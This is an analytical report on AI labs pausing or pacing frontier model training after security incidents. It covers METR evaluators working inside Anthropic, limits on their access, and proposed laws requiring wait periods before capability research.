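OpenAI meant its pauses to be temporary. Altman said that the Hugging Face attack forced the company to pause model training, Axios reports. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart of its largest planned training run to 28 August. In September the company paused training of its latest models again after further incidents, and the Associated Press reported that training would resume once OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI was responding to failures of its own security and never offered to stop building general agents.

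Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The company says that no incident caused the delay and that it may extend the postponement. It will not be clear until 2027 whether Anthropic keeps to this plan. Even if it does, six weeks is only about a third of the open-weight gap, and competitors have not waited. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count.

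Anthropic also kept releasing stronger models after its first call to slow down. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the September essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, with Mythos limited to approved organisations. The company now says it will hold back new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse. An Anthropic product manager said the company had "called for pacing, not pausing". This matches what Amodei wrote, but it makes the pacing hard for outsiders to observe.

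Evaluators were supposed to solve this problem. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six researchers from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI, have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October. In November METR found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and estimated that perhaps 80% of the increase came from AI doing AI research. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. thezvi concludes that the laboratories have done useful things but have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

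Acting alone, Anthropic bars a new frontier model from capability research for 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. The difference is understandable, because a law would make American rivals wait too. According to *Punto Informatico*, such a law is more likely to pass in the new Congress, which will have a Democratic majority, but Trump could veto it. It would also leave Chinese companies free to continue, and a 90-day wait is a large part of a four-month lead.
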